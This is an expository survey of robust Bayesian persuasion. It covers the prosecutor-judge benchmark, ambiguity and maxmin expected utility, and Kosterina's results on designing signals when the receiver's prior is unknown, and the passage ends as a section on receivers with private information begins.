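# Worst-case evaluation in persuasion and communication games: how a sender should speak when the receiver's beliefs are unknown

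## Persuasion, and the sender's worst case

In economic theory, persuasion means influencing what someone does by controlling what they learn. A prosecutor chooses which forensic tests to order, a school chooses how finely to grade, or a drug company designs a clinical trial, and then a judge, an employer or a regulator acts on the results. Economists call the party who designs the information the sender and the party who acts on it the receiver. The standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), though its central mathematics goes back to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's work on repeated games.

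That model assumes that the sender knows what the receiver believes before she communicates, what he wants, and that he will hear from nobody else. Robert Wilson complained in 1987 that game theory relies too heavily on assuming that players' beliefs about one another are common knowledge, and Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) apply this criticism to persuasion in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*. A growing body of work drops some of these assumptions. In these models, the sender can list the receivers she might face but cannot say how likely each one is, and she judges each way of communicating by the worst result it could give her with any receiver on the list.

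### The persuasion game

The game starts with a state ω, the fact the receiver cares about and does not know, which belongs to a finite set. Sender and receiver share a prior μ₀, a probability for each state, and every state has some chance of being the true one. Before anyone learns the state, the sender picks a signal π, a rule that fixes the probability of each message in each state. The receiver sees which rule she picked. Chance then draws the state and a message m. The receiver reads the message and works out his posterior by Bayes' rule:

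μₘ(ω) = π(m | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ_ω′ π(m | ω′) μ₀(ω′)

He then takes the action that maximizes his expected utility at that posterior. If two actions tie, he takes the one the sender prefers. Without this tie-breaking assumption, the sender could often get as close as she liked to the best payoff but never reach it.

In a persuasion game, the sender commits not to distort or hide the message once it has come out. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption with cases where law or custom binds the sender. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. In cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled in 1982, the sender instead learns the state first and then sends any message she likes, and her choice of message does not directly affect her payoff. The receiver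 therefore has to work out what a sender with her motives would say in each state, and a message gets its meaning only from equilibrium play. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender never gains more in such a game than she does with commitment.

### Which beliefs a signal can produce

A signal gives the receiver different posteriors after different messages. Write τ(m) for the overall probability of message m. Bayes' rule, rearranged, gives τ(m) μₘ(ω) = π(m | ω) μ₀(ω). Add this up over all messages and the right-hand side becomes μ₀(ω), because the message probabilities in any one state sum to one. So

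Σₘ τ(m) μₘ = μ₀

and the posteriors average back to the prior. This is Bayes plausibility. A sender can make the receiver more confident of guilt after some messages only by making him less confident after others.

Bayes plausibility is also the only restriction. Suppose the sender wants posteriors μₘ with probabilities τ(m), and these posteriors average to the prior μ₀. She can set π(m | ω) = μₘ(ω) τ(m) / μ₀(ω). In each state these numbers sum to one because the posteriors average to the prior, and the signal produces the posteriors she wanted. She can therefore choose a distribution of posteriors directly, without first specifying tests or witnesses.

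Let v̂(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds posterior μ and acts on it. With two states, μ is a single number and v̂ is a curve. A signal with two messages picks two points on the curve, one on each side of the prior μ₀, and her expected payoff is the height at μ₀ of the straight line between them. Signals with more messages average more points. All the points she can reach this way lie in the convex hull of the curve, so her best payoff is the height of the hull's highest point at μ₀. As a function of the prior, this height is the concave envelope V, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v̂. The best signal therefore gives her V(μ₀), and she gains from persuasion exactly when V(μ₀) is greater than v̂(μ₀). She should reveal nothing if v̂ is concave, and always reveal the state (full disclosure) if it is convex.

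### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has become the field's benchmark. A defendant is either guilty or innocent, and the prosecutor and judge both put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so he convicts when his posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. She designs the investigation and must report its full outcome.

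If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If her investigation settles the question, he convicts only the guilty and she wins 30 percent of her cases. Her best signal is in between. It always sends the message "guilty" when the defendant is guilty, and sends it with probability 3/7 when he is innocent. The judge therefore hears "guilty" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and his posterior after hearing it is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, just enough to convict. Only innocent defendants produce the message "innocent", so the judge acquits when he hears it. He convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that 70 percent are innocent. He is not deceived, since he knows the rule and why the prosecutor chose it.

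The concave envelope V confirms that she can do no better. Her payoff v̂ is 0 for posteriors below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward, so V rises along the line 2μ until it reaches 1 at μ = 0.5 and stays flat afterwards. At μ = 0.3, V is 0.6. The same bound follows without the envelope. Conviction requires a posterior of at least 0.5 and the posteriors average 0.3, so the probability of conviction cannot exceed 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

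The optimal signal leaves the judge exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting when he hears "guilty". If he strictly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could send that message for a few more innocent defendants and win more often. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a similar result holds much more generally. Outside some knife-edge cases, whenever an optimal signal leaves the receiver uncertain about the state, it leaves him indifferent between two actions.

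If the judge is slightly more sceptical, with a prior of 0.29, and the prosecutor uses the same signal, the judge's posterior after "guilty" is 0.29/(0.29 + 0.71 × 3/7), about 0.488, and he acquits. He also acquits after "innocent", so he never convicts, and the prosecutor's payoff drops from 0.6 to 0. The payoff also drops to 0 if the judge has the original prior but requires a posterior of 0.51 to convict, or if the original judge acquits when his posterior is exactly 0.5.

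The prosecutor can fix this with little loss in convictions, provided she knows she needs to. If she lowers the rate of false "guilty" messages from 3/7 to 0.4, the judge with prior 0.29 reaches a posterior of about 0.505 and convicts, while her conviction rate, calculated from her own prior, falls only from 0.6 to 0.58. Hu and Weng (2018), in *Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, trace the general difficulty to the same source. Optimal signals usually leave the receiver indifferent, so a small change in his belief can change his action sharply.

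### Ambiguity and maxmin expected utility

A prosecutor who does not know which judge she will face needs some way to compare signals. If she had a probability for each kind of judge, she could average over them. An older literature studies the case where she has no probabilities she trusts, which Daniel Ellsberg called ambiguity.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, imagined drawing a ball at random from an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 if the ball is red than if it is black. Most would also rather win if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. Each choice looks sensible, but no set of probabilities supports both. The first requires red to be more likely than black, while the second requires the reverse, since yellow wins in either bet. Together, the choices violate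 the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a prize common to both options should not affect the choice between them. This principle is one of the axioms from which Savage had concluded that a rational person acts as if she held a single probability distribution.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put the questions to colleagues as hypothetical bets, and cited a similar experiment by the economist John Chipman in support. He was struck that many respondents, including Savage, saw the conflict with the axioms, thought about it and kept their answers. Ellsberg attributed the difference to the quality of a person's information, meaning its amount, its reliability and how far the sources agree.

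The decision rule that most of the persuasion literature uses for such cases comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1989. Their decision maker has a utility function u and a whole set C of probability distributions over the states. She values an act f, meaning anything that pays off differently in different states, by

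J(f) = min over P in C of ∫ u(f) dP

and she chooses the act with the highest J. In Ellsberg's urn the admitted distributions give red 1/3, black some number λ between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remainder. Give the prize a utility of 1. A bet on red is then worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0, because there may be no black balls. A bet on red or yellow is worth 1/3, because there may be no yellow ones, and a bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3. The rule reproduces the common answers. It takes the minimum over distributions and not over outcomes, which matters here: every one of the four bets can end in $0, so someone who looked only at the worst outcome would be indifferent among them.

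Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms on choice, most of them ordinary. The decision maker can rank any two acts, and her rankings are transitive and do not jump when an act changes slightly. If one act is at least as good as another in every state, she ranks it at least as high overall. She is not indifferent among all acts.

The remaining two axioms are the most important to the theory, and both concern hedging. Someone who values a bet on black and a bet on yellow equally can toss a coin to decide which to hold. Whatever the urn contains, the toss gives her a 1/3 chance of winning, so the mixture is worth 1/3, while each bet alone is worth 0. Under the axiom of uncertainty aversion, mixing two equally good acts never makes her worse off.

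The usual independence axiom rules this out, because it requires that mixing two acts with the same third act in the same proportion leave their ranking unchanged. Mixing each of the two bets half and half with a bet on yellow turns the first into the hedge, worth 1/3, but leaves the second a bet on yellow, worth 0. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore use a weaker condition, certainty-independence, which keeps independence only for mixtures with an act that pays the same in every state, since such an act cannot hedge anything.

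Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person satisfies their axioms if and only if she chooses as if she had some utility function and some closed, convex set C of probability distributions, and maximised her minimum expected utility over C. Her choices determine C uniquely. On this reading, C describes her attitude, much as a subjective probability does. They also mention a second reading, in which C is the set of distributions that a statistical problem leaves open, and the rule becomes Abraham Wald's minimax criterion of 1950. Papers on persuasion mostly use the second reading. They specify the set as part of the problem and cite the axioms to justify taking a minimum over it.

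### The sender's problem

Let Θ be the set of receivers the sender admits as possible, and let a_θ(m) be the action that receiver θ takes after message m. Signal π gives her, against receiver θ,

W(π, θ) = Σ_ω μ₀(ω) Σₘ π(m | ω) v(a_θ(m), ω)

and she solves

max over π of min over θ in Θ of W(π, θ).

The inner minimum is the signal's worst-case payoff, or guarantee. A signal that attains the outer maximum is worst-case optimal. Authors often describe the minimum as the move of an imagined opponent called Nature, who sees the signal and then picks the receiver who gives the sender the lowest payoff. Whether Nature should move second is a separate question, and the answer matters. The sender still averages over guilt and innocence with her prior, as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would, and she is pessimistic only about what she does not know about the receiver.

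A sender who fears the worst about the receiver's beliefs has little reason to expect him to favor her when he is indifferent, so Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, break ties against her in the worst case. Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, build the same assumption into a set of axioms for senders. While Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms concern choices among acts in general, these concern choices among signals, each paired with a menu of actions open to the receiver. The sender values a signal by its worst possible leak, where a leak replaces the signal with a more informative one that every decision maker would weakly prefer. The distinctive axiom is that her fears about leaks do not depend on the menu. Kitano and Yanagita also assume that nothing leaks when she sends nothing, which is reasonable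 if the receiver can only check the report he is given but fits poorly if an unexpected witness might come forward.

### What the set may contain

The formula leaves Θ open, and authors have filled it in different ways.

The sender may be unsure of the receiver's prior. *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (2023) describes a model by Kosterina (2022) in which the sender has her own prior and knows only that the receiver's prior belongs to some set. The sender and receiver may simply disagree, and Nature can pick any single prior in the set as the receiver's.

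The sender and receiver may instead start from the same prior, but the receiver has picked up private information that the sender cannot see. Hu and Weng give the example of a rating agency whose investors also read newspapers and the Internet. The agency knows the possible channels but not which one reached which investor. In their model, Nature chooses a distribution of private beliefs within a known range, and the distribution must average to the common prior, by the same logic as Bayes plausibility. The model reduces to the standard one if the range contains only the prior, and the sender faces full ambiguity if it contains every belief.

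The averaging requirement can change the guarantee even when the range of beliefs is the same. Suppose the prosecutor's prior is 0.3, the judge's belief may be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, and she sends the message "guilty" for every guilty defendant and one in three innocent defendants. That message convinces any judge whose belief before hearing it is at least 0.25. If Nature picks the judge's prior, it picks 0.2, he never convicts, and the guarantee is 0. If Nature picks his private information instead, it cannot always keep him at 0.2, because his beliefs must average 0.3. The worst case for the prosecutor puts him just below 0.25 about two-thirds of the time and at 0.4 the other third. At 0.4, he hears "guilty" and convicts with probability 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6, so the guarantee is about 0.6/3 = 0.2.

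Finally, the sender may know the receiver's beliefs but not his preferences. Gradwohl and colleagues assume that she knows the receiver's utility from each action in each state only to within a small interval, with no distribution over the interval. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (2021) assumes instead that the sender knows the average receiver type and nothing else about the distribution of types. With two states and two actions, unknown preferences and unknown priors have much the same effect, since a judge who demands stronger proof behaves like one who began with more doubt. With more actions the effects differ, because a change in the receiver's utilities can mean that he never chooses a particular action, whatever he believes.

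### Why not put probabilities on the list?

A Bayesian will ask why the sender stops at a list, since she can surely turn whatever she knows about judges into weights. She would then maximize her expected utility, the weighted average of W(π, θ) over θ, instead of the minimum.

In the prosecutor's case, one can compute how much the disagreement matters. Suppose there are two possible judges, with priors 0.3 and 0.25, and an indifferent judge still convicts. The benchmark signal wins a conviction with probability 0.6 against the first judge and 0 against the second. A more cautious signal, which mislabels one innocent defendant in three, convinces both judges and wins a conviction with probability 0.3 + 0.7/3, about 0.533, against either. A prosecutor who maximises the minimum chooses the cautious signal. A Bayesian chooses it only if she puts the chance of facing the sceptical judge above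 one in nine. If that chance is one in a hundred, the cautious signal yields about six fewer convictions per hundred cases, on average.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2008) take the objection further in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*. They argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as letting sunk costs affect a decision or preferring not to receive information. They also doubt that the mathematical objects this literature calls "beliefs" are really beliefs. The charges about behaviour seem strongest when a person makes a series of decisions and learns between them. The sender in a persuasion game commits once, before she has learned anything, so she has fewer chances to make either mistake.

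A Bayesian who is unsure about the judge will also leave herself a margin if the risk is large enough, so the judge's fragility is not an argument against using probabilities. It only counts against treating one guess about the receiver as certain.

Ellsberg gives the Bayesian a better reply. Even if a person can always weigh the candidate distributions and combine them into one, he points out, she can still ask how far to rely on the result. This is a separate judgement, and it cannot change the weights because they already reflect all her evidence about the likelihoods. Dworczak and Pavan make the same point about the prosecutor, who may well have beliefs about whether a witness will turn up but "does not fully trust her beliefs". In the example with two judges, the choice depends on whether the sceptic's chance is above or below one in nine, and a prosecutor may be unable to tell one in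 twenty from one in five. In a later exchange, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede in *Rejoinder* that Bayesian method does not settle what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one.

This supports caution more convincingly than it supports judging signals by their minimum payoff. A sender can distrust her probabilities to varying degrees, but the maxmin rule ignores them altogether once the set of possible receiver types is fixed. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* shows that, in a two-state model, when the state the sender hopes for has a probability below 1/2, her maxmin payoff is strictly lower than her payoff under any single belief about receiver types, even the most pessimistic. Savage's alternative, minimising the largest regret, is less severe in some cases. The maxmin rule also still requires an arbitrary choice. The sender no longer needs to assign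 a probability to the sceptical judge, but she has to decide whether to include him in the set, and if she does, he alone may determine her signal.

The sender can use evidence to decide which priors to consider. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025), the sender observes how a population with the receiver's preferences acted after receiving messages she could not see, and she considers every prior that could explain their behavior.

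## When the receiver's prior is unknown

Many courts assign judges to cases at random, so a prosecutor may have to gather her evidence before she knows who will hear it. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, works out which signal a sender should choose in this situation. The only change to the game is that the sender doesn't know the receiver's prior.

### The most sceptical judge

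In the earlier example, the judge's prior could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, while the prosecutor's is 0.3. Under her benchmark signal, a judge who starts at 0.2 and hears "guilty" raises his probability of guilt to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 3/7), about 0.37, and acquits. He also acquits after "innocent", so in the worst case the signal never produces a conviction.

It may seem that she needs a signal that works against a whole interval of judges, but with two states she only has to think about one of them. A judge with prior p convicts after message m if

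p π(m | guilty) ≥ (1 − p) π(m | innocent)

and a higher p makes this easier to satisfy. Any message that convinces the judge at 0.2 therefore convinces every other judge in the interval, whatever the rest of the signal looks like. Nature always picks 0.2, and the prosecutor can design her signal for that judge.

A judge with a prior of 0.2 convicts only after a message that is at least four times as likely under guilt as under innocence. The prosecutor can therefore send such messages for innocent defendants at most a quarter as often as for guilty ones, so her payoff cannot exceed 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/4 = 0.475. She gets this payoff by sending "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for one in four innocent ones. This assumes, as Kosterina does, that an indifferent judge convicts. If he acquits, she has to send "guilty" for slightly fewer than one in four innocent defendants. Rosenthal's prosecutor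 infers the possible priors from a court's 40 percent conviction rate and chooses the same signal, because the lowest prior consistent with that rate is also 0.2.

If the judge turns out to share the prosecutor's prior, her caution means she wins 12.5 fewer convictions per hundred cases than she could have. She still does much better than the 30 she would win with full disclosure. The guarantee depends entirely on the bottom of the interval. Lowering the bottom from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the guarantee to about 0.38, while raising the top from 0.4 to 0.9 has no effect. She therefore has to plan for the most sceptical judge she cannot rule out, who may well be the one she knows least about.

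### When the sender knows that the receiver disagrees

Since Nature's choice never changes, the prosecutor might as well know that the judge's prior is 0.2 and simply disagree with him. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, solved this problem for any finite number of states. In their model, the two players agree on the probability of each message in each state and disagree only about how likely the states are. Neither rules out any state. If the sender's prior is p_S, the receiver's is p_R, and some message takes the sender to posterior q, then the receiver's posterior is

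q_R(ω) = q(ω) r(ω) / Σ_ω′ q(ω′) r(ω′), where r(ω) = p_R(ω) / p_S(ω).

The signal does not appear in this formula, so each sender posterior corresponds to exactly one receiver posterior. The sender can therefore write her payoff as a function of her own posterior and take the concave envelope at her own prior. When the prosecutor's prior is 0.3 and the judge's is 0.2, r is 2/3 for guilt and 8/7 for innocence, and the judge's posterior reaches 0.5 when the prosecutor's reaches 12/19, about 0.63. Her payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at that point, and the envelope at 0.3 has height 0.3/(12/19) = 0.475, as before.

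Disagreement alone can make persuasion worthwhile because it changes what the sender expects to happen, even though it gives her no new ways to move beliefs. In an example from Alonso and Câmara, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project, and his effort equals the benefit he expects the project to bring his agency. The benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. The bureaucrat already expects a benefit of 1.7 and the politician expects only 1.1, so it seems she should keep quiet.

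She can do better with a pilot study that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. His expectation drops to 1.5 if it is and rises to about 1.83 if it is not. She thinks the probability that it is not 1.5 is 0.9, while he thinks it is only 0.6, so she expects his effort to average 1.8. If they shared a prior, no study could raise his average effort.

Alonso and Câmara prove that the sender gains from some signal for almost every pair of sender and receiver priors when there are at least three states, the receiver's action equals his expectation of the state, and the sender's payoff responds smoothly to his action. This holds even if her only aim is to make the receiver as badly off as possible.

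They also consider a sender who does not know the receiver's prior but has a probability distribution over it. She averages her payoff over the possible priors and takes the concave envelope of the average. If a signal strictly helps her when she knows the receiver's prior, it also helps when all the possible priors are close to that one. This result relies on the payoff being smooth, so it may not hold for the prosecutor, whose payoff jumps at the belief where the receiver starts to convict.

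### Three states and no fixed worst prior

With more than two states, the sender can no longer pick out the most sceptical receiver in advance. Kosterina shows this with a small example, retold here as a drug approval. The drug's safety is 0, 1 or 2. The regulator approves it if he expects its safety to be at least 1.6, and the company wants approval however safe the drug is. Regulator A gives safety levels 0, 1 and 2 the probabilities (0, 1/2, 1/2), and Regulator B gives them (1/2, 0, 1/2). The company does not know which regulator it will face.

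Suppose the company's signal sends one message for safety 1 and 2 and another for safety 0. After the message for 1 and 2, Regulator A expects 1.5 and rejects the drug. Regulator B has already ruled out safety 1, so he concludes that the drug is fully safe and approves it. A is therefore the worst case. Now suppose the signal instead groups safety 0 with safety 2 and reveals safety 1. After the message for 0 and 2, A concludes that the drug is fully safe, while B expects 1 and rejects it, so B is the worst case. The worst case depends on the signal, and a signal designed to persuade one regulator can fail with the other.

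To convince both with the same message, the company can send "approve" with probability 1 when safety is 2, x when it is 1, and y when it is 0. After this message, A expects safety to be (2 + x)/(1 + x) and B expects it to be 2/(1 + y). Both expectations equal 1.6 when x = 2/3 and y = 1/4.

A company that knew the regulator's prior would choose certain approval in some states and no approval in others. It would use an in-between probability in at most one state, where any higher probability would make the regulator stop following its recommendation. Here two states have in-between probabilities. Both lie on the curve 0.4/(1.6 − w), where w is the drug's safety, so the company can get a less safe drug approved less often.

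### Kosterina's theorem

In the general model, the state w is a number in an interval, and the receiver approves if his expectation of w is at least a threshold w*. The sender has a prior with density f. She knows that the receiver's prior puts at least (1 − a)g(w) on each state, where g is the density of a reference prior and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures her ignorance. The remaining weight, a, can lie anywhere, even on a single state. If a is 0, she knows his prior is the reference prior, and if a is 1, she knows nothing about it.

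Kosterina suggests interpreting this as a large sample of past cases, of which both players have seen a share 1 − a and only the receiver has seen the rest. The sender then knows part of the evidence behind the receiver's opinion. Kosterina also assumes that the reference prior gives some weight to states above w*, and that the most pessimistic receiver rejects if he learns nothing.

To find the best signal, start with signals that have a single message recommending approval, which every possible receiver follows. Let s(w) be the probability of this message in state w. Above w* the sender should always send it, since this wins approval and makes the message more convincing. A receiver with prior F follows the recommendation if his expected gain from approving good states covers his expected loss from approving bad ones:

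∫ (x − w*) s(x) dF(x) ≥ 0.

The receivers who are hardest to convince put all of their free weight a on one state w below w*. For them the condition becomes

a (w* − w) s(w) ≤ (1 − a) ∫ (x − w*) s(x) g(x) dx.

The right-hand side is the same number, c, whichever state w they have picked. So s(w) can be at most c/(w* − w), which is a hyperbola. Approving a drug that falls short by 2 lowers the receiver's expectation twice as much as approving one that falls short by 1, so the sender can get it approved only half as often. Every other prior is at least as favourable as some mixture of these extreme ones, so a message that convinces the extreme receivers convinces everyone.

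If c were a fixed number, the sender would go up to the bound in every state. But c depends on the signal. Wherever the reference prior puts weight below w*, recommending approval there lowers the integral and so lowers c for all the other states. Bringing state w into the signal wins her f(w) × c/(w* − w) and lowers the integral by g(w) × c. Her gain per unit of lost credibility is therefore

I(w) = f(w) / (g(w)(w* − w)),

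which Kosterina calls the importance index. It is high for states that the sender considers likely, that lie close to the threshold, and to which the receiver need not give much weight. She brings in the states with the highest index and stops at some cutoff t.

Kosterina's theorem confirms that this is the best she can do with any signal, however many messages it has. The optimal probability of approval is

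- 1 in every state from w* upward
- min{c/(w* − w), 1} in the states below w* with I(w) ≥ t
- 0 in the remaining states.

Two messages are enough to achieve this. Her proof covers signals with finitely many messages in each state, and she conjectures that the result holds for all signals.

In an early draft of *Persuasion with Unknown Beliefs*, Kosterina (2017) works out a simpler case that can be calculated by hand. The sender knows only that the receiver gives probability at least β to states of at least k, where k is above w*. Then c = β(k − w*)/(1 − β), and there is no cutoff. Suppose safety scores run from 1 to 10, the regulator needs an expected score of 6, and he gives probability at least 1/4 to a score of 8 or more. Then c is 2/3. A drug that scores 5 is approved with probability 2/3, one that scores 4 with probability 1/3, and even one that scores 1 with probability of about 0.13.

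If the company and the regulator shared a known prior, the company would get every drug above some cutoff score approved and none below it. The regulator would approve some mediocre drugs but never the most dangerous ones. When the company is unsure of the regulator's beliefs, he may approve any drug, including the most dangerous. But drugs with similar scores then have similar chances of approval, whereas with a known prior the chance jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff.

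The hyperbola depends on how freely the receiver's prior can vary. In Kosterina's set, a regulator can put all his free weight on a single level of safety, so the bound has to hold at every level separately. If every possible regulator had to spread that weight over a range of levels, the company could exceed the bound in a narrow band by staying slightly below it elsewhere. The exact form of the solution therefore depends on whether real regulators hold such concentrated suspicions.

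### Why the receiver's behaviour is unique

The theorem also establishes that all optimal signals lead to the same probability of approval in every state, except possibly in a set of states with zero probability under the sender's prior. Kosterina proves this under the extra condition that no sizeable group of states shares exactly the same importance index.

Suppose that in some band of states the sender recommends approval sometimes, but less often than the bound allows. If she slightly raises the probability of recommending approval in one of these states, her payoff changes in proportion to I(w) minus a constant, which measures the approvals she loses elsewhere as her credibility falls. She should raise the probability further if this difference is positive and lower it if it is negative. An intermediate probability can be optimal only if I(w) equals the constant, which the extra condition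 rules out for all but a negligible set of states. So in almost every state, she either recommends approval as often as the bound allows or never recommends it.

The sender now has only the cutoff to choose. Lowering it adds states that are worth less and less to her, and Kosterina shows that the net gain from adding more of them changes sign at most once. There is therefore one best cutoff, and it determines c.

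The optimal signal is not unique. The company could replace "reject" with a message that states the drug's exact safety, and the regulator would still reject everything below 6. In the draft, Kosterina also constructs an optimal signal that sometimes reveals states above w*, although whether it is optimal depends on how a receiver reacts to a message he had thought impossible.

### Why the set of priors must be rich

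The derivation of the hyperbola assumed a single approval message that every receiver follows. The sender may do better without this restriction, and with only Regulators A and B she does.

Suppose the company thinks that safety 0 and safety 1 are equally likely and that safety 2 is impossible. The signal that convinces both regulators then wins approval with probability 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 11/24. An alternative signal has two messages, "blue" and "green". The company sends blue when safety is 0, green when it is 1, and each half the time when it is 2.

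Regulator A has ruled out safety 0, so he takes blue as proof that the drug is fully safe and approves it. After green he expects safety 4/3 and rejects it. Regulator B approves after green and rejects after blue, when he expects only 2/3. The company knows that one of the two messages will work but not which one, and it expects to send each half the time. Its guarantee is therefore 1/2, which is better than 11/24. This result does not depend on the company's odd certainty that the drug is not fully safe. Blue and green remain better than the hyperbola signal as long as the company gives safety 2 a probability below 1/13.

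This works because each regulator is certain of something that the company can exploit. It fails if there is a third regulator whose prior is halfway between theirs, (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). He expects 1 after blue and 1.5 after green, so he rejects the drug either way and the guarantee falls to 0. The hyperbola signal still convinces him, because it leaves a regulator with any mixture of A's and B's priors exactly indifferent after "approve". Its guarantee therefore stays at 11/24 even if the set contains all the mixtures, and is now higher than that of the blue and green signal.

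Kosterina's set of priors always contains the mixtures she needs, but the list of priors that an actual sender faces may not contain them. For example, a prosecutor may know that her case will go to one of two judges, and know both of their priors. She is then in the same position as the company facing only A and B. If there are more than two states, she can't use the theorem to decide what to do.

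To prove the theorem, Kosterina has to show that no combination of messages beats the bound. For any signal, she constructs a possible prior that limits the probability of approval to at most c/(w* − w) in every state below w*. Economists usually simplify such problems with the revelation principle, which lets them replace each message with the action it leads to, but she can't do that here because blue leads A to approve and B to reject.

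The construction is simplest when every possible prior puts weight 1 − a on a single state k above w* and the remaining weight a is free. A message is more credible the more often the sender uses it in state k, so Nature divides the free weight among the messages in proportion to their use in that state. In the drug example, k is 2 and a is 1/2, and the company uses blue and green equally often at safety 2, so each message gets weight 1/4. Below the threshold, blue occurs only at safety 0 and green only at safety 1, so Nature puts 1/4 on each of these states, which gives the halfway prior (1/4, 1/4, 1/2).

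If a message can come from several low states, Nature also has to divide the message's weight among them, in proportion to the loss the receiver would expect from wrongly approving in each. This definition is circular, because the expected losses depend on how likely the states are, which depends on how Nature divides the weight of all the messages. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself maps some point to itself, guarantees that a consistent division exists. Under the resulting prior, each message that still convinces the receiver has a limited probability in each low state, and these limits sum to at most the bound.

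According to the draft, Nature would gain nothing by choosing the prior after the message, because the optimal signal has one approval message that every possible receiver follows.

### How ignorance changes the signal

When the sender knows less, she seeks approval in more states but gets it less often in each. Kosterina proves that as a rises, the cutoff t falls, so the signal covers more states, and c falls as well. The exception is a signal that already covers every state and so cannot expand.

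The three-state example shows both effects. If the company knows it faces the regulator with the prior (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), it can either win approval for every drug with safety 1 and an eighth of those with safety 0, or give up on safety 1 and win approval for half of those with safety 0. It prefers to give up on safety 1 if it thinks safety 0 is more than 8/3 times as likely. If the regulator may instead be A or B, giving up on safety 1 no longer makes the company more credible to B, who had ruled out safety 1 anyway. To convince both, the company seeks approval with probability 2/3 at safety 1 and 1/4 at safety 0. If it must also convince a more pessimistic regulator with the prior (2/3, 0, 1/3), the probability at safety 0 falls to 1/8.

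As a approaches 1, the signal expands to cover all the states below w*, but the probability of approval in those states falls to zero. As a approaches 0, the signal approaches the one she would use if she knew the prior. A sender with a slight doubt about the receiver's prior therefore needs to change her signal only slightly, but if she ignores the doubt she could lose everything, as the prosecutor found with the judge at 0.29.

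The sender's own prior affects the receiver's behaviour only through her choice of which states to leave out. If the reference prior puts no weight below w*, she gains no credibility by leaving any state out, because a pessimistic receiver can move all his free weight to another bad state. She therefore covers every state, and her own beliefs do not affect the signal. Kosterina shows that they affect it in every other case.

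The sender's beliefs still affect what she expects to earn. The draft shows that she benefits when bad states are more spread out, because the hyperbola curves upward. With the numbers used above, a drug certain to score 4 wins approval with probability 1/3, while one equally likely to score 3 or 5 wins it with probability 4/9. A company worried about the regulator's beliefs may therefore prefer to develop the riskier drug.

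### Who gains from the sender's ignorance

The sender never gains from a longer list of possible priors, because her worst case is then taken over a larger set. The receiver often gains. A judge with a prior of 0.3 is right 70 percent of the time if he hears no evidence. He is right equally often under the benchmark signal, which the prosecutor chooses if she knows his prior. If she thinks his prior might be as low as 0.2, she sends "guilty" for only one in four innocent defendants, and he is right 82.5 percent of the time.

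A judge whose prior really is 0.2 gains nothing, because the prosecutor designed the signal to leave him indifferent. Similarly, in Kosterina's model, receivers with the most extreme priors in the set gain nothing from the sender's ignorance, while the others are strictly better off than if she had known their priors.

More ignorance of the receiver's prior on the sender's part does not always help the receiver. If the signal already covers every state, more ignorance only makes mistaken approvals rarer, and he benefits. If it does not, more ignorance also extends the signal to states where he had been making no mistakes. Kosterina constructs a case in which this second effect outweighs the first. The receiver puts a good deal of weight on a band of bad states that the sender considers very unlikely. When she is fairly well informed about his prior, she leaves the band out, and he always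 makes the right decision. When she knows much less, she covers the band too, he sometimes approves in states where he should not, and both are worse off.

Based on these results, Kosterina suggests that courts could delay announcing which judge will hear a case until the prosecutor has collected her evidence, or pair prosecutors with judges they have not worked with before. The case for this is strongest when the prosecutor would otherwise know the judge's views well. If she is already unsure of them, making her slightly less sure could leave the judge worse off, at least when guilt comes in degrees. When guilt is a yes-or-no matter, adding a more sceptical judge to those she thinks she might face can only reduce the number of innocent people she convicts.

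## When the receiver has private information

A judge who is more sceptical than the prosecutor may simply disagree with her, or he may know something she does not. Kosterina reserves her model of unknown priors for the first case, in which the sender controls everything the receiver learns, as when a jury may consider only what it hears at the trial. Hu and Weng analyse the second case, which includes a consumer who also talks to friends about an advertised product. In one of their examples, a school decides what to print on its transcripts, but employers also learn about students from their extracurricular activities, and the school does not know which activities a given employer will hear about.

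### A shared prior and a private clue

As before, sender and receiver share the prior μ₀, and Nature chooses a distribution of private beliefs that averages to it. The receiver forms his private belief p from a private clue, then updates again after reading the sender's message. The sender knows only that p lies in a closed, convex set containing the prior.

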